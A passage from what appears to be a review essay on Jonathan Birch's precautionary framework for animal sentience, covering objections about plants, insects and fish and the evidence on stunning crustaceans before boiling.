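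Birch's exclusion of plants is more controversial. Lakhany, in another of the 2026 commentaries, argues that it undermines the framework's neutrality. Birch counts the view that all living things are conscious as reasonable, yet he requires a kind of evidence that people who hold this view consider irrelevant. Keeping the requirement means taking a side, but without it all life would qualify and the framework would give no guidance.

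Birch anticipates part of this objection in his book, where he says that someone can believe plants are conscious and still admit that the belief is too speculative to base laws on. Some people who hold the belief may not admit this. Still, any policy has to leave out some possibilities, and requiring test results is less arbitrary than most ways of doing so. It also lets defenders of plant sentience change the classification by producing such results.

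Commentators who focus on the science mostly call for more research. Briffa and Sneddon see unresolved problems in how to define and measure sentience, but think the book makes a compelling case for further study. Macri and Giurfa, who study honeybees, suggest looking at emotional states in insects as well as trace conditioning, which even decerebrate guinea pigs seem capable of.

### The price of precaution

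Critics of this approach worry that its defenders underestimate the harm of protecting animals that don't feel pain. In 2019 the marine biologist Howard Browman and colleagues questioned the evidence for pain in fish, and warned that rules that assume fish feel pain could restrict research, fish farming, angling and commercial fishing. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) discuss the more radical possibility that, if consciousness is enough for moral standing, taking insects seriously might require large sacrifices from humans.

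Birch replies that calling an animal a candidate only starts a discussion about which precautions are proportionate. He proposes that panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, consider whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how society treats similar cases. He expects the panels to reject bans on driving or pesticides, although both kill huge numbers of insects. For new kinds of farming, he suggests a licence that requires companies to follow a welfare code and to pay for any research needed to write it. He would ban octopus farming, because octopuses are solitary and injure each other when crowded.

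Fischer and colleagues also doubt that protecting insects would be very burdensome. They note that chickens have some legal protection, yet farmers still keep them in enormous numbers and at very high densities. The same example suggests that legal protection might not help insects much. Adenitire has a similar concern about Birch's framework, which looks for principles that people with very different ethical views can all accept. He worries that this approach may lead to the lowest standard of protection that any of them would agree to.

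Precautions can also increase the suffering they are meant to prevent. For example, farmers could kill insect larvae at a younger age, when they are less likely to be sentient. But younger larvae are smaller, and Birch points out that farmers might then have to raise far more of them to produce the same amount of protein. If the young larvae can suffer, the total suffering could increase.

Stunning crustaceans before boiling them may not work as intended. Birch describes experiments in which lobsters and crayfish dropped into boiling water showed intense nervous activity for over a minute, and sometimes for two and a half. A leading commercial stunner stopped the animals from responding to touch by causing something like an epileptic seizure. Stunned crayfish still showed a nervous response in boiling water, but it was much weaker. The 2021 report recommended a ban on boiling these animals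 without stunning them first, which seems reasonable given how much stunning reduced the response. But we can't tell from a stunned crayfish's stillness whether it is unconscious or only paralysed.
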